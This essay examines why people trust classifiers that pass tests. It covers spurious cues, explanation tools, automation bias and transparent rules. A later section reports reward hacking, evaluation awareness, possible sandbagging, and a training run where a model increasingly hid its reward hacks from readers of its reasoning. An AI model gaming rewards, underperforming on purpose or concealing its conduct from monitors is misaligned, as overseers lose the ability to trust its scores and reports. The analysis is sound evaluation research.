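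Accuracy can fall further when the training data contain a strong enough link. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained language models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The models scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the familiar pairings and 0.40 to 0.51 when a fact came in another subject's pattern. The researchers created the link on purpose, so the experiment shows how far accuracy can fall but not how often this happens. Branwen had asked for examples of systems in real use that biased data had made worthless. The insect, horse and pneumonia classifiers don't qualify because researchers found the faults before anyone depended on them.

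His last objection is that a badly chosen goal is more dangerous than a badly chosen set of photographs. In one of his examples, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it went round in circles hitting them and never finished the race. No amount of extra data would have fixed this, and with a better learning method the program would only have collected the points faster. Lapuschkin and colleagues found something similar in a network that played a pinball video game. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. It really did earn its score this way, so it would have passed any further test on the same game.

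Geirhos and colleagues also count such behaviour as shortcut learning, though the loophole is in the reward instead of the data. In current models the two problems can be hard to separate. Developers now often train models by rewarding correct final answers, and Cho and colleagues point out that a correct answer based on one image then gets the same reward as one that combines several. When they gave more of the credit to the parts of an answer that depended on several images, three models gained between 2.6 and 6.0 points on their test. These studies measure accuracy, so they don't settle whether bad goals do more harm than bad data. But they suggest that better photographs alone would not be enough, since a model can also learn the wrong cue from its reward.

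## Why people trust a system that passes its tests

When a person scores well on a test, they have usually done so for the right reasons. A recruit who picks out the tanks in 100 photographs has almost certainly looked at the tanks, because people notice much the same things and hardly anyone would think to judge by the sky. People naturally expect the same of a program, even though it doesn't share this tendency with the people who test it.

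Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a different failing. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. In his review of Gigerenzer's book, Forbes says a vigilant driver could have saved her by overriding the system. If the driver was relying on the car to watch the road, the crash was an example of automation bias.

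Automation bias is relying too much on a system in a single case, such as one X-ray or one stretch of road, whereas the tank fallacy is misjudging why the system has succeeded across many cases. A doctor who knows that the pneumonia network may be recognising hospitals can still accept one of its answers without checking it at the end of a long shift. A manager who takes the network's high score as proof that it recognises pneumonia has committed the tank fallacy, even if the hospital's doctors check every X-ray themselves. The fallacy can lead to automation bias, since someone who believes that a program detects tanks has little reason to look at the pictures.

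### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people would recognize a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

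The judges were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw the classifier's answers for ten photographs, and eight of the answers were correct. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf with no snow in the picture. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

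The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues had developed, and answered again. LIME hides different patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula showing which patches mattered most for that one classification.

Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. At least five students must have initially distrusted it without mentioning snow, so people can be rightly suspicious without having found the fault. Because 25 and 3 add up to more than 27, at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier after the explanations.

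The sample was small, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. The students also had an easier task than the researchers in the tank story. Both mistakes they saw suggested that the system was relying on snow, whereas the tank network made no mistakes on its held-out photographs.

People sometimes retell this study as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, in which a network meant to learn the difference between dogs and wolves learned about snow and grass instead. Branwen corrects this by quoting the paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues say they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". The experiment therefore shows how people judge a faulty classifier, not how often such faults arise.

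The same paper also examines a fault that nobody planted. Researchers had long used 20 newsgroups, a collection of online posts that includes discussions of Christianity and atheism. Headers, authors' names and other details often give away which group a post came from. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on posts with many of these giveaways removed. On the held-out test, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, half on each. The first got 57.3% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the second got 69.0%.

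Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, without machine learning expertise, were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations from both. Others improved the worse classifier by marking words that seemed irrelevant, and three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people examined many errors on these posts without noticing the problem.

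### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to see and name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted three cues in the training pictures: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding a cue to a picture switched its answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

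They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. They compared three kinds of explanation with the classifier's answers alone. The explanations were a map of the pixels that mattered most, a ranking of the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, and a measure of how much the classifier relied on a predefined concept, such as stripes.

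None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible.

A pixel map can only highlight what is in the picture, so if the picture has no hospital tag, the map cannot show that the classifier relies on tags. A concept score can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of. Adebayo and colleagues also found that pixel maps could mark a planted cue as important when the classifier did not rely on it.

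The wolf study conflicts less with these results than it seems to, because nearly half of its students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. The tools can still help specialists. Lapuschkin and colleagues used one to discover the copyright mark in the horse pictures, a real fault that nobody had planted. But they were searching for faults in a way that few customers would.

A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to rate different kinds of explanation tool on one scale when the user does not know the cue. Its conclusion is more hopeful, that some tools may be effective. But the scores rate the tools, and a person looking at an explanation may still miss a difference that a calculation can detect. Adebayo's experiment with people remains more relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust a classifier.

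### Safety tests and written reasoning

Developers now test models for safety as well as accuracy, and a good safety score raises a similar problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings of OpenAI's safety report on the two new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, which may change how a model behaves.

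A model that behaves well everywhere would get the same score as one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The tank story is an imperfect analogy for this, because the clouds were an accident that the researchers could have avoided by taking photographs on a sunny day. Developers can't remove the difference between a test and real use, so they can only try to make tests hard to recognise.

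Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as the challenge grows, and concludes that a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground. He adds that, without a change of course, we can safely assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That claim goes further than the evidence. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so more awareness does not show that the scores are wrong, but it does make them weaker evidence about behaviour in ordinary use.

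Awareness of being tested could also lower a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some tests of dangerous biological skills, where a low score is reassuring. Mowshowitz worries about "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one way to check how a model earned its score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. It involves reward hacks, ways of earning credit without doing the task as intended, like the boat-racing program that circled for points. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

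In the results that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, which on its own would look like progress. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of the hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

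This was a single small run, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning would have caught most of them. But anyone who took the cleaner reasoning as proof of better behaviour would have been wrong. This too is only an analogy with the tank story, because here the training itself had made the evidence less reliable.

### What can justify trust

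Testers can change the conditions, as in the four-way test of tanks and weather, but they have to guess which condition matters. Collecting cases from a different source is cruder but requires no guess. Testing the newsgroup classifier on web pages about religion revealed its flaw without anyone first having to work out which words it relied on. But a system that does well on a second source may still fail on a third.

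Knowing which cue a classifier uses is in one respect more useful than knowing its score. Someone who knows that it responds to snow can predict how it will fail in places where nobody has tried it. But the cue is hard to discover, and the explanation tools gave little help to people who didn't already suspect a problem. Discovering it is easiest when the model never had access to the intended cue, as with the one that answered questions about chest X-rays without receiving any.

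A long record of use can also justify trust, as it does for Waymo's cars on the streets they already drive. But ruling out rare failures takes a very long record. The calculation that put the error rate below about 3% after 100 correct answers puts it below about 3/*n* after *n* correct answers. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million uses without a failure. Somebody also has to notice each failure, and it is doubtful that anyone would notice a tank or a tumour that the program missed.

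Checking every output removes most of the need to trust the system. AI models can now write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step against fixed logical rules. Once a proof passes, it does not matter whether the model found it through insight or by luck. Automation bias can lead a person to skip steps when checking a model's work, but it does not affect Lean's checks. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

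This works for proofs because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. To check a tank detector's answer, a person has to look at the photograph, and someone who looks at every photograph hardly needs the detector. Checking only the photographs it labels "tank" saves time but doesn't catch the tanks it missed.

### Transparent algorithms

Gigerenzer's remedy is to use algorithms that people can read. He argues that in uncertain situations these will often predict as well as opaque ones, and he calls this the transparency-meets-accuracy principle. Besides the flu rule, his evidence includes a contest to build explainable models that predict which borrowers will default. A team from Duke University entered a simple visual tool that was at least as accurate as any of its rivals.

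The journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2022) printed an extract from *Klick* in which he describes several families of such algorithms. Some use one good reason, like the flu rule. Others give a few features simple weights. One car insurer's score gives 40 points of weight to hard braking and acceleration, 30 to speeding, 20 to driving at night and 10 to driving in cities. There are also short decision lists, such as this one for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

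1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

People can see what this rule relies on without having to infer it from the rule's score, so the tank fallacy hardly arises. A young man can see that his age and sex are enough to count against him, and he can object.

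Being able to read a rule does not show whether it will keep working. Gigerenzer admires the historian Allan Lichtman's method for predicting American presidential elections, which asks 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly about the party in power, and predicts that the party will lose if six or more answers are "no". Lichtman used it to predict Donald Trump's victory in 2016, although Gigerenzer concedes that the rule was meant to predict the popular vote, which Trump lost. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost.

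The principle is modest, since "often" allows for many exceptions. Gigerenzer's examples also tend to involve a few features that mean something to people, such as age or previous offences. The newsgroup experiment gives him some indirect support. Removing the giveaways lowered the score on the held-out test by 5.4 points but raised it on the new web pages by 11.7, so a held-out score can exaggerate the advantage of a model that uses every available cue.

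As a member of Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, Gigerenzer helped propose that companies disclose the features and logic of any algorithm whose scores seriously affect people's lives, such as credit scores. Credit agencies objected that people would then change their behaviour to trick the algorithm. He replied that encouraging better behaviour is one of the stated aims of such scores, and that trickery becomes a problem only when an algorithm uses a substitute for what it is supposed to measure. His example is a health insurer that rewards customers for belonging to a gym without checking whether they exercise.

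The agencies also objected that nobody can make deep neural networks transparent. Gigerenzer agreed, but answered that commercial scoring systems rarely use them. He also accepts that deep networks do well with images. His remedy has little to offer for the tank detector, because a photograph is not a short list of meaningful features. The 1966 program had only 400 weights, which would fit on a single page, but someone reading them would still have struggled to tell whether the program was detecting tanks.
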